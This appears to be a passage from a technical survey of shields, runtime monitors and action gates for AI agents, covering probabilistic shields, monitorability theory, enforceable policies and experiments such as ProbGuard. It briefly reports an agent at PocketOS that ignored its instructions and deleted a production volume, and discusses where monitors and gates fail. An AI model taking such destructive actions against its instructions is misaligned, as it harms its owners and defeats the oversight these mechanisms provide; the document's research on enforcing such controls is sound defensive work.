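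Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank, and the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Computing a shield took at most two seconds where they report a time. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest the shield prevented every violation without changing the score, and in most of the other tests the shielded agents learned faster. The environments were small and had simple rules, though, and the abstraction described the grid worlds exactly. The results show that a shield works when its model is right, which the proof had already established, and that it needn't make learning worse.

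### When some risk is unavoidable

This classical kind of shield blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however small the probability. In an uncertain environment that may leave the agent with almost nothing to do. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks instead. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. For each available action *a*, a program computes val(*a*), the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes *a* and then makes the safest possible choices. The lowest of these values is optval. The shield allows *a* if

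δ · val(*a*) ≤ optval

where δ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer sets. At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 everything does. Here is how three actions fare with δ = 0.5, when optval is 0.02:

| val(*a*) | 0.5 × val(*a*) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.03 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 0.100 | No |

Now suppose all three actions are dangerous, with values of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95. The shield allows all of them, because half of the highest value is 0.475, which is below the lowest value, 0.60. Raising δ to 1 would block the other two, but no setting of δ would block the action with a 60% chance of a violation.

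Jansen and colleagues chose a relative threshold because a fixed limit on risk could leave the agent with no permitted action. That is a serious problem for a robot surrounded by moving vehicles, which has to do something, but an agent about to delete data can usually wait and ask. If waiting carries no risk, optval is 0, and the formula blocks every action with any risk, for any positive δ. A fixed limit, with a referral to a person when no action passes, seems better suited to irreversible calls.

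The shield can also let risk accumulate, because val(*a*) assumes that every later choice is the safest one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the safest route has a 10% chance of ending badly. The agent can also take two optional risks, each of which alone raises the total to 19%. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows each one, because half of 19% is less than 10%. An agent that takes both has a 27.1% chance of ending badly. If the owner's limit was 20%, the agent would exceed it, even though either risk alone would stay within it.

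In the experiments, Jansen and colleagues used shields that looked ten steps ahead. They trained agents to play Pac-Man, where the ghosts move unpredictably, and to drive a forklift in a simulated warehouse. The share of Pac-Man games won during training depended heavily on the size of the game:

| Maze size and ghosts | Won without shield | Won with shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|
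| 9 × 7, one ghost | 4% | 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 4% | 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 1% | 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 0% | 0% | 5.5 hours |

With three or four ghosts, ten steps were too few to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded, but the shield still raised the average score. In the warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the share of successful runs from 16% to 71%.

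Heck and colleagues prove that, in general, no shield can enforce a fixed limit on total risk without blocking some agents that respect it. Suppose a coin toss puts the agent in one of two situations, each with a safe action and a disastrous one, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. An agent that would choose disaster only after heads stays within the limit, and so does one that would choose it only after tails. If the shield blocks the disastrous action after heads, it interferes with the first agent. If it allows the action after heads, it must block it after tails to stop an agent that would choose disaster in both situations, and it then interferes with the second agent. The shield can't avoid this because it observes only the situation that occurs, while the limit applies to the total risk across both.

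Their solution is to give up on allowing every acceptable agent and to build shields that allow as many as they can. In one test, a simulated delivery drone had to keep its probability of reaching a bad state at or below 20%:

| Shield | Actions allowed | Probability of a bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 20.7% | 0% |
| A variant of the δ-shield | 100% | 24.0% |
| New shield, built during use | 53.8% | 16.0% |
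| New shield, built from recorded runs | 65.6% | 20.0% |

The new shields stay within the limit and block far fewer actions than the classical one. But in most of the tests, the version built from recorded runs needed about 40,000 construction steps to come close to its best performance. The version built during use blocks a risky choice the first time it comes up. A company that deletes a few volumes a month would wait a long time for the benefit. Both versions also require knowing all the probabilities in the environment.

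### Computing and changing shields during a run

Much of the computation behind a shield goes into analysing states that the agent never reaches. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, avoid this by computing the shield while the agent runs. As the agent carries out one decision, their program builds a small model of what could happen around the next one and checks the available choices before the agent has to make it.

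They tried it on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In the worst case, looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second, looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and looking close to 30 steps ahead took minutes, since the time grows exponentially with the number of steps. With a 15-step shield, the agent won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% without one, and it never lost through a collision during training. The time needed would not be a great obstacle for a language-model agent, which often spends seconds on each call. The limitation is that the analysis covers only the steps within its horizon. An agent may delete a backup hundreds of calls before a disk failure makes that backup necessary.

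Rules can also change during a run. A robot in an unfamiliar building finds new obstacles as it moves, and each one adds a place it must avoid. With ten possible rules there are 1,024 combinations, so preparing a shield for each quickly becomes impractical. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, prepare one shield per rule and combine them when needed. In each state, the combined shield keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow.

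Combining rules can create a dead end. If one rule allows only a left turn and another only a right turn, the combined shield allows nothing. The program therefore removes such states, then any state from which the robot can't be sure of avoiding them, repeating this until no dead ends remain. In navigation tests, the shields kept the robot safe every time. Preparation took minutes, and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield.

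The robot must also be in a state from which the new shield can keep it safe. Corsi and colleagues ensure this by treating everything the robot hasn't yet sensed as unsafe. The equivalent for an agent with tools would be to forbid every unfamiliar service, much as Waghmare and Sufi give unclassified tools the strictest label. The method also requires a complete list of the possible rules in advance, so it can handle new combinations of those rules but not new rules.

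### Incomplete, noisy and late information

The shields described so far rely on accurate information about the current state. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) remove this requirement in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. Their shield keeps the set of all states consistent with what the agent has observed, and allows an action only if it is safe from every state in the set. The designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not their exact probabilities. The number of possible sets makes this approach difficult, since an environment with only 20 states has over a million of them.

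This describes the PocketOS problem rather well. The agent had not checked whether the volume belonged to staging or production, so its observations were consistent with both. A shield of this kind would have blocked the deletion until a listing of services ruled out production, provided the shield's model included the possibility that the volume belonged to production.

Sensors may also be wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) replaces the shield's yes-or-no verdict with a probability that an action is safe, computed from noisy sensor readings. The shield then adjusts the agent's policy towards safer actions. This makes learning smoother, but an irreversible action that has become less likely can still happen.

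Shields may also have to work with delayed information. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields that stay safe under worst-case assumptions about the delay, and test them in a driving simulator. The longer the delay, the more possibilities the shield has to allow for. The list of services attached to a volume is always slightly out of date, so a worst-case shield would allow the volume to be deleted only with a lock or a conditional write at the hosting company.

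### Attempts with language-model agents

All of these shields require a list of the possible actions and a model of what they do. A Pac-Man player has at most four moves, but an agent with a command line can write any command, and the effect of a command may depend on a script the agent wrote a minute earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that this need is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

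Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to learn the model from recorded runs. The system, whose earlier name was Pro2Guard, works in four steps:

1. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. Every situation then becomes a short string of yeses and noes.
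2. The system records runs of the agent and counts how often each string follows each other one. This gives a Markov chain, a table of probabilities for the next state given the current one.
3. During a new run, it looks up the probability that the agent will stay out of the unsafe states from here on.
4. If that probability falls below a threshold θ, it stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

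Rare events are a problem for the counting step, because a transition that never occurred in the recordings would get a probability of zero. The system therefore adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. If state i occurred nᵢ times, led to state j nᵢⱼ times and has kᵢ possible successors, the estimate is

P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Suppose the agent has been in a state eight times, and the state has two possible successors, one of which is unsafe and has never followed. Adding one imaginary observation of each successor gives the unsafe one an estimated probability of (0 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 10%. With so few real observations, the imaginary ones have a large effect on the estimate.

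Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They recorded 30 runs of each task to learn the chain.

| Response to a predicted risk | θ | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
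| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the unsafe runs, but also most of the task completions. The warning balanced safety and task completion better at the same threshold, but it is only advice. The version for LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, never overrides the agent's choice. The agent at PocketOS ignored its instructions, and an agent like that could also ignore a warning.

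The researchers also tried the method on driving software that doesn't use a language model. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms. It warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. Stricter thresholds gave earlier warnings in some scenarios, but the false alarm rate on safe runs was 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7.

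In theory, the method guarantees that with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. For the household tasks, the strongest version of this guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs, far more than the 30 that the researchers used. They say they were testing usefulness, not certifying the models. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past. More runs won't make up for a missing fact such as "this disk also holds the backups".

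A Markov chain describes what tends to happen when this agent acts in its usual way. Unlike a shield, it has no separate entry for each action, so it can't show which available calls would keep the agent safe, and it has no winning region. If the owner replaces the underlying model with a newer one, the old recordings may no longer describe the agent. The method also needs repeated runs of the same task. An owner can collect these in a simulator, but it isn't practical to collect 30 of them by deleting production databases.

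Other systems for language-model agents use the word "shield" more loosely. ShieldAgent (2025) weighs how relevant each safety rule is to a situation, and Wang, Poskitt and colleagues classify it as a monitor that reacts only when a violation is imminent or has happened. *MENTOR* (2026) applies the word to procedures that an agent must follow. It compares such systems on eight criteria, including whether a language model extracts the rules automatically, whether decisions are made without a language-model judge, and whether the shield can track an open duty and keep the agent from finishing until the duty is done. These features are useful, especially the last, which turns "eventually send a confirmation" into a condition on ending the task. But none of the eight criteria concerns a model of the environment. In the strict sense, these systems are gates with contracts, closer to ContrAgent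 than to the water-tank shield.

A true shield seems feasible for a small part of an agent's work. A hosting company could describe each volume by a few facts, such as whether a service uses it, whether a tested backup exists elsewhere and how old that backup is. It could also list the operations that change those facts and what other people might do in the meantime. A shield for one volume would have fewer states than the water tank, and it could enforce the 24-hour backup rule. It would protect only against damage done through those operations, and somebody would have to repeat the work for every other service.

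### The dispute over world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that the approach can extend much further. It proposes a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A shield has roughly the same parts on a small scale.

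They argue that the world model doesn't have to be complete or exact. It can be limited to what matters for a given task, and where knowledge is poor it can allow for a wide range of outcomes, as the tank's abstraction does with the inflow. AI systems could also write much of the model, with people auditing the result. The British research agency ARIA has backed a programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million.

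Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, not the world. Applying it to the world requires an accurate model and accurate data about the starting conditions, and Dickson doubts that anyone will have either for the most important threats, which involve biology and human society. Better AI wouldn't necessarily help, because much of the problem is missing measurements rather than a lack of reasoning.

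Allowing for a wide range of outcomes partly answers this objection, but it can make the shield block useful actions. If the model allows almost any outcome for an action, a worst-case shield will block it. An email to a customer could in principle lead to a lawsuit, and if the model includes that possibility, the shield will stop the agent from writing to customers at all. Probabilities would help, but somebody would have to justify them.

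How far the argument holds probably depends on who controls the environment. Railway's engineers wrote the software that deletes volumes, so they could in principle specify exactly what a deletion does to the disk and its backups. Nobody could do the same for the rental desks or for what a reader does after opening an email. A proof about the model is therefore less useful when an action's consequences depend more on people.

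Shielding research from 2026 has not settled the matter, because it mostly takes the model as given. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that computes shields automatically, but the user still has to supply the model in a formal modelling language, along with the safety property and the acceptable probability. For a worst-case guarantee, the tool can treat chance events as an opponent's moves, but only if the model contains those events. Heck and colleagues leave environments with partly known models to future work. Computing the basic safety probabilities took less than a second for their test cases, the largest of which had about 87,000 states, so at that scale obtaining the model is harder than doing the computation.

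The 2017 construction by Alshiekh and colleagues requires the controller to succeed only in environments that match the abstraction. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts it as a win for the controller. If a shield's model left out the fact that deleting a volume also deletes its backups, losing them would count as an impossible event, and the shield's guarantee would still formally hold. A harness can watch for such events and halt the agent when one occurs, but only after the volume has been deleted.

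## Which conditions a gate can enforce at all

Even a gate with a perfect model of its environment couldn't enforce every rule, because some rules depend on events after the action is final, on the passage of time, or on what the agent would have done in other circumstances. The rules a gate can enforce by intervening also differ from those a monitor can check by watching a run. A monitor can detect that a refund is more than 48 hours late, but a gate can't keep that time from passing. Conversely, a system that holds payments back can enforce some rules whose violation no monitor could detect.

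### What watching can settle

Suppose a monitor has seen a finite trace u, and the run may continue in any way, possibly forever. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart developed a scheme that gives the monitor three possible verdicts on a rule:

- *True*, if every possible continuation of u satisfies the rule. Then u is a good prefix.
- *False*, if every possible continuation breaks the rule. Then u is a bad prefix.
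- *Undecided*, written "?", if some continuations satisfy the rule and others break it.

Three simple rules for an agent come out quite differently:

| Rule | Can a finite trace confirm it? | Can a finite trace refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never sends anything after the user revokes its access | No, because it could still send something later | Yes, one late message is enough |
| A confirmation eventually arrives | Yes, as soon as it arrives | No, because it could still arrive |
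| Every request is eventually answered | No, because a later request could go unanswered | No, because the answer could still come |

Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced the term "monitorable" for this difference in 2006. In the usual form of their definition, a rule is monitorable if every finite trace has some continuation that leads to a verdict of true or false. The first two rules are monitorable and the third isn't. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages*, use the established term "ugly prefix" for a trace after which no verdict is possible. For the third rule, every trace is an ugly prefix, including the empty one, so a monitor would use computing time without ever reporting a verdict.

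A rule can be monitorable even if a monitor cannot catch every violation of it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers have read the 2006 definition in two ways. The weaker reading requires only that some trace leads to a verdict, while the stronger requires that a verdict stay reachable from every point in the run. Even under the stronger reading, the rule "the agent never deletes a production volume, and it eventually makes a backup" is monitorable, because a deletion could refute it at any time. But an agent that deletes nothing and never makes a backup also breaks the rule, and the monitor never reaches a verdict. A monitor can catch every violation only if the rule is a safety property.

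If a run may stop at any moment, a single monitor also cannot detect both every success and every failure, unless all runs satisfy the rule or all runs break it. The empty run already satisfies or breaks the rule, so the monitor would have to give its verdict before the first event. Verdicts are final, so that verdict would apply to every run.

The verdict on a contract with several clauses doesn't follow from the verdicts on the individual clauses. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) discusses this observation by Bauer and colleagues, and treats "?" as the absence of a verdict, not as a third truth value. Suppose one clause requires that volume v always exist, and another that the agent eventually delete v. Before the run starts, each clause is undecided, but the contract is already false because no run can satisfy both. If the second clause instead requires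 a backup, each clause is still undecided, and so is the contract. A harness that tracks clauses separately would miss the contradiction in the first contract until the agent deleted v.

Most agent sessions end, which settles some of these questions, such as whether the agent sent a confirmation it had promised. But some effects arrive after the session ends, such as a refund that may take three days to reach the customer. If the missing confirmation is for a payment, a check at the end of the session happens after the money has gone.

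### Rules that a monitor can check in part

Chen and colleagues replace the yes-or-no question of whether a rule is monitorable with four answers: a monitor can still confirm the rule, refute it, do both, or do neither. This helps engineers find mistakes in their rules. Consider these two versions of an approval rule:

- *Always, if the agent requests a deletion, no deletion happens until a person approves.*
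- *If the agent requests a deletion, no deletion happens until a person approves.*

Both versions are monitorable. But in temporal logic, a rule without "always" applies only to the first step of the run. If the run begins with anything other than a request, the second version is true at once, and the monitor can shut down before the agent has deleted anything. A monitor can refute the first version but never confirm it, while it can confirm or refute the second. If an engineer expects that a rule can only be refuted and finds that it can also be confirmed, they have probably left out an "always". Chen and colleagues built a tool, Monic, that computes whether a monitor can confirm or refute a given rule, and it was correct on a standard set of 97 rules and on six of their own.

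A monitor can catch only some violations of the first version. It can catch a deletion without approval. The run also breaks the rule if the agent asks for approval and nobody ever replies, but a monitor can't detect this from any finite trace, because a reply could still come. With the weaker "until", which doesn't require approval to ever arrive, the rule becomes a safety property and the monitor can catch every violation.

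Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022) argue in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now* that engineers shouldn't discard a rule because a monitor may never reach a verdict on it. For any rule P, they construct two other properties. The first is the narrowest safety property that contains P, and a monitor for it reports exactly the violations of P that a finite trace can show. A monitor for the second reports exactly the confirmations of P that a finite trace can show. A monitor that runs both can also detect when neither will ever produce a verdict, and stop.

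For example, suppose a rule requires a run to begin with either an order for a single report, which must eventually arrive, or a subscription, after which reports must keep arriving forever. If the run begins with neither, the monitor flags a violation. If it begins with an order, the monitor waits for the report and, once it arrives, confirms that the run satisfies the rule. If it begins with a subscription, the monitor immediately stops without a verdict, because no finite number of reports can show that they will keep arriving.

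A gate can also use the safety version of a rule. For the rule "the agent never transfers more than $500, and a confirmation eventually follows every transfer", the safety version is just the $500 limit, which a gate can enforce. Something else has to ensure the confirmations. Every rule of this kind splits into a safety property and a liveness property, a classic theorem for which Amjad and colleagues give a new, computer-checked proof. For some rules, though, such as "a confirmation eventually follows every transfer" on its own, the safety version permits everything, so a gate enforcing it would never block a call.

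### What a deadline changes

A time limit makes the third rule in the table checkable, as it does for the 48-hour refund. A monitor can show that "every request is answered within 48 hours" is false, but it can never confirm that the rule is true, because a later request could still miss its deadline.

Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, give a test that a program can apply to the text of a rule. It involves counting negations. "Always X" means the same as "not eventually not X", so the rule without a deadline,

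always (request → eventually answer)

is equivalent to

not eventually (request and not eventually answer)

The outer "eventually" is inside one negation, and the inner one is inside two. A monitor can detect every violation of a rule if each "eventually" without a deadline is inside an odd number of negations, and every success if each is inside an even number. (The full test also covers "until", of which "eventually" is a special case.) This rule has one of each, so it qualifies for neither guarantee. Adding "within 48 hours" gives the inner "eventually" a deadline, so it no longer counts. The outer one is inside a single negation, so a monitor can now detect every violation.

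When a condition has a deadline, its verdict can also change without a new event. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman et al., 2025) gives the example of a rule that event *a* must occur within the first 10 seconds and event *b* must not occur within the first 20. If *a* occurs after 3 seconds and some other event after 7, the verdict is still undecided. At 22 seconds, with no further events, it is true. A monitor for an agent therefore needs its own timer. If it ran only when the agent made a call, and the agent crashed after promising a refund, the monitor would never report that the refund was late.

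Grosen and colleagues also propose attaching to the undecided verdict the earliest time at which a definite verdict is possible. They prove that a program can compute this time, and can decide whether a timed rule is monitorable, when the rule is written as a deterministic automaton, which never has a choice between two moves. For nondeterministic automata, no program can decide monitorability in every case. For rules without timing, a program can always decide monitorability. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, lists this problem as PSPACE-complete for a common kind of automaton, so a program can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, but the time it needs may grow exponentially.

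### Stopping a run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider analysed mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program if it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties.

Such a mechanism monitors only one run, so whether a run satisfies the rule must depend on that run alone. The mechanism has no information about later steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it can't allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will repair it. It also has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it would never act. A rule that meets all three requirements is a safety property.

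Schneider's standard example is the rule "no sending after reading a file". The monitor is an automaton with two states. In the first, the program may do anything. Reading a file moves the automaton to the second, where any attempt to send ends the run. Schneider stresses that the rule's effectiveness depends on how "send" is defined, since a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure. An agent with a command line has more ways to send than anyone is likely to list.

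A monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. This is a safety property because any violation shows in a finite trace. But time keeps passing after the program halts, so the monitor can't prevent a violation. Halting would enforce the rule if the limit were in program steps instead of seconds.

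The rule that a company must always have a recent backup outside the volume has the same problem, because a backup grows older whether or not an agent does anything. At PocketOS, a gate that blocked all of the agent's calls could have stopped the agent from making things worse, but it could not have kept the backups recent.

A gate can enforce a minimum waiting time by delaying the action. Grosen and colleagues mention the rule that the Therac-25's control program must wait eight seconds before switching between X-ray and electron modes. The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Railway's promise not to erase a deleted volume for 48 hours also sets a minimum wait. Whoever controls the action can keep that promise by doing nothing, whereas a promise to answer a customer within 48 hours requires somebody to act.

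Schneider also gives a partial substitute for rules about what must eventually happen. A monitor can't ensure that a seller who has taken a customer's money will provide the service, but it can prevent the seller from doing anything else until the service is complete. Similarly, a gate could block most other calls after a payment until the agent has sent a confirmation. The agent might still stall, but it couldn't move on to the next customer without sending the confirmation.

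### Holding actions and releasing them later

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than stop the program. They use two standards for enforcement. A monitor is sound if every run it outputs obeys the rule, and transparent if it leaves runs that already obey the rule essentially unchanged. Without transparency, a monitor could often enforce a rule trivially by blocking everything.

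The stronger monitor, called an edit automaton, can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions of its own. This lets it delay actions by reporting to the program that each one has succeeded, holding them in a queue, and carrying out the whole queue once the sequence obeys the rule. Database transactions use the same idea, in that either all the changes take effect or none do.

A monitor that can hold actions can enforce the rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment". It holds each payment until the agent sends the confirmation, then releases both. Without a confirmation, the payment never goes out. The monitor therefore enforces a liveness property, even though it could never detect a violation by observation alone.

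The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings satisfy it, so the monitor keeps reaching points where it can safely empty its queue. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. But a small change in the payment rule takes it out of this class. Suppose each payment needs its own numbered confirmation, and the agent always makes the next payment before confirming the previous one:

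pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, pay 4, confirm 3, …

Every payment here eventually gets its confirmation, but after the first payment, at least one is always unconfirmed. A monitor that must preserve the order of the actions would hold everything forever. If the owner let it reorder them, it could avoid this by releasing each payment together with its own confirmation.

A gate can enforce many more conditions if every run ends. Ligatti and colleagues showed in earlier work that an edit automaton can then enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished run, as long as doing nothing satisfies the rule. A harness that could hold all of an agent's effects until the end of the session could therefore test almost any condition on the whole session before anything became visible outside.

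The difficulty is holding all the effects. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't wait to see what a program does with the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email, because no reply comes until the email has been sent. Similarly, the payment rule works only if the agent writes the confirmation itself. If the confirmation has to come from the recipient's bank, it can't arrive while the payment is held. A monitor may also be unable to carry out a held action later, because the action depends on the time or needs a secret key that only the program has. KAIROS ran into the same limit when agents fetched web pages.

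### When the action is final

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which conditions a gate can still enforce when it must decide before an irreversible action and can't delay it. The gate can use the actions that have taken effect so far, the action the agent proposes, and correct answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. It can allow the action, block it or substitute another. Ray's strict standard of transparency requires that if the proposed run obeys the rule, the gate must let every action through unchanged at the moment the agent proposes it.

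Ray's first theorem states that such a gate can enforce a rule, provided that some run satisfies it, if and only if two conditions hold:

- The rule is a safety property.
- The gate can recognise, from its memory and the answers to its questions, whether the actions so far could still be part of a permitted run.

One direction of the proof is easy. If both conditions hold, the gate blocks exactly those actions that would make a violation certain. A run can break a safety property only through such an action, so the gate stops every run that would break it. The gate never blocks a permitted run, because a permitted run contains no such action.

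For the other direction, suppose the rule isn't a safety property. Then there is a forbidden endless run x = x₁, x₂, x₃, … such that every finite beginning of x can be continued into a permitted run. Suppose the agent proposes the steps of x in order. The gate must allow x₁, because some permitted run starts with x₁ and the gate can't yet distinguish that run from x. The same holds for every later step, so the gate allows all of x, even though x is forbidden.

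Ray gives the example of a rule that an agent must confirm each payment after making it. The gate must allow the payment because the agent may go on to confirm it, which would obey the rule. If the agent does nothing instead, the money is already gone and the gate has no action left to block. An edit automaton avoids this problem only because it can delay the payment.

Ray proves that letting a gate substitute actions doesn't extend the class of rules it can enforce. The gate is also still restricted to safety properties if it makes random decisions or refers blocked actions to a person who always chooses a safe action. The theorem doesn't cover people who make mistakes.

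The result depends heavily on the strict transparency requirement, which an owner can often do without. The owner could change the rule to "no payment goes out until its confirmation is ready to send", which is a safety property. This rule blocks some harmless runs in which the agent would have written the confirmation afterwards, but the agent can easily adapt. Alternatively, the harness could send a standard confirmation itself after every payment. Transparency rules this out because the agent might have been about to send its own, but few customers would mind receiving two. Neither option ensures that the confirmation arrives, since the mail server could fail after the payment has gone through.

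A gate can enforce only the part of a postcondition that can be checked before the irreversible action. It can require a tested backup before a deletion or a signed contract before a payment, but it can't enforce the later restoration of the data or delivery of the goods. Those later results need a follow-up check, a compensation, or a person who takes responsibility for them.

The theorem's second condition is harder to meet in open-ended settings, because someone has to choose the gate's questions in advance. If none of them covers whether a production service uses a volume, the gate can't enforce a rule about production volumes, even though the rule is a safety property. The theorem also assumes that every answer is correct, but some answers, such as whether an email contains personal data, are matters of judgement. Ray deals separately with judges that make mistakes.

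### Rules that can never fire

A gate can enforce a rule correctly and still be useless if a mistake in the rule keeps it from ever blocking anything. The owner would see no violations in the log and might conclude that the agent is behaving well. This is a particular risk when a language model writes the rules. A program that checked whether each rule can ever block an action would be a valuable safeguard.

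Ray proves that if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no program can predict for every rule set, before the agent runs, whether any sequence of calls could trigger a block. The proof relies on Marvin Minsky's result that a machine with two such counters can carry out any computation. One can therefore write a rule set that triggers a block exactly when a given program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a program halts. The gate can still enforce these rules, because at each call it only has to update its counters and check the result, which is easy.

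The counters can be ordinary account balances. A rule might keep a running balance for each of two accounts, adding deposits, subtracting withdrawals and treating an empty account differently. It may be possible to analyse individual rules like this, but a language that allows them freely has no complete checker.

Ray also describes a restricted language for which a checker does exist. In this language:

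- Counters only go up.
- A rule compares a counter, or a counter plus the amount in the current call, with a fixed number and never with another counter.
- Rules about individual recipients, users or files look only at that one recipient's, user's or file's own records.

The language still covers many rules that companies want. One is a limit on the total that an agent may transfer to any recipient in a day. For each recipient and day, the gate keeps the amount spent so far and allows a transfer if

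spent + amount ≤ limit

Each day starts a new counter, so no counter ever has to go down. The gate needs a trusted clock to determine the date. It can also enforce quotas and rules such as "log in before access" and "send nothing after the user revokes access".

Two shortcuts make the analysis possible by bringing the problem into PSPACE. First, once a counter has passed its limit, its exact value no longer matters, so the checker can treat all higher values as one. With a limit of $500 in whole dollars, it needs to consider only the values from 0 to 500 and "over 500". Second, if any sequence of calls can break a per-recipient rule, a sequence involving a single recipient can break it, so the checker needs to follow only one recipient.

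The rule "Never pay out more than has come in" cannot be expressed in the language because it compares two counters. Ray notes that allowing such comparisons can restore the full power of counters that go down, even if each counter only goes up. An owner who wants a checkable rule set might replace this rule with a fixed daily limit on payments, which is cruder but easy to analyse.

### Rules about several runs

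Suppose an agent is negotiating to buy a used car. Its owner has told it that the most they will pay is $5,000, and that the seller must not learn this. The agent offers $4,000. Whether the limit influenced the offer depends on what the agent would have offered if the limit had been $8,000, which the trace doesn't show.

Schneider uses rules about information flow to show that some security policies depend on more than a single run. Whether information flows from one value to another depends on how the two vary together across all possible runs. Researchers now call such policies hyperproperties. A gate observes only one run, so it can't exactly enforce the rule "no secret influences what the agent sends".

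A gate can enforce a stricter rule that the agent may not send anything after reading a secret, which also prevents secrets from influencing messages. The session guard in Waghmare and Sufi's software works this way. But in the car example, this rule would also block the offer, which is the purpose of the task.

A shield can't exactly enforce the limits on total risk that Heck and colleagues studied, because those limits are also rules about several runs.

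Watching several runs can reveal some violations that a single run can't. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) considers a server that must obey the rule "if you are able to accept a query at the start, you must not also be able to close the connection". Neither a run that starts with a query nor a run that starts by closing the connection breaks this rule by itself. Together, they show a violation because the server can do both from the same starting state. The paper identifies exactly which rules in its logic a monitor can refute in this way, and shows how to work out from the text of a rule how many runs the monitor may need.

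The method is less reliable for states after the start of a run. Suppose a rule says that after accepting a query, a server must not be able to both answer it and allocate more memory. One run shows a query followed by an answer, and another shows a query followed by a memory allocation. Together, these runs refute the rule only if accepting a query always leads to the same state. Otherwise, the query could have left the server in a different state in each run.

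An engineer could test whether the car-buying agent's secret limit affects its offers by running the agent twice in a sandbox, changing only the limit. If it offers $4,000 in one run and $6,500 in the other, the limit may have influenced the offer, but the difference could also be chance, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. To find out, the engineer would have to fix the random choices or repeat each version many times and compare the results. If the offers are the same, that is some evidence that this particular change made no difference, but other limits might still matter.

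Some rules require that another run be possible, even if nobody has observed it. Opacity, for example, means that for every run involving a secret, there is another possible run that doesn't involve it but looks the same from outside. Observed runs can't show that no such run exists. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) therefore lets the engineer supply a function that builds the missing run, which the monitor then compares with the observed one. The method extended monitoring to opacity and other rules of this form, and often found violations faster. For an agent, the function would have to build a run that the agent could have produced, which is hard to guarantee without a model of how the agent behaves.

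This works best before deployment, when an engineer can change the secret and run the agent again. When the agent is about to send a real offer, the gate has only one trace. If the task allows the delay, the gate can first rerun the agent on a copy, or it can apply the stricter rule and ask the owner to approve the message.

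## When a model or a person has to judge the condition

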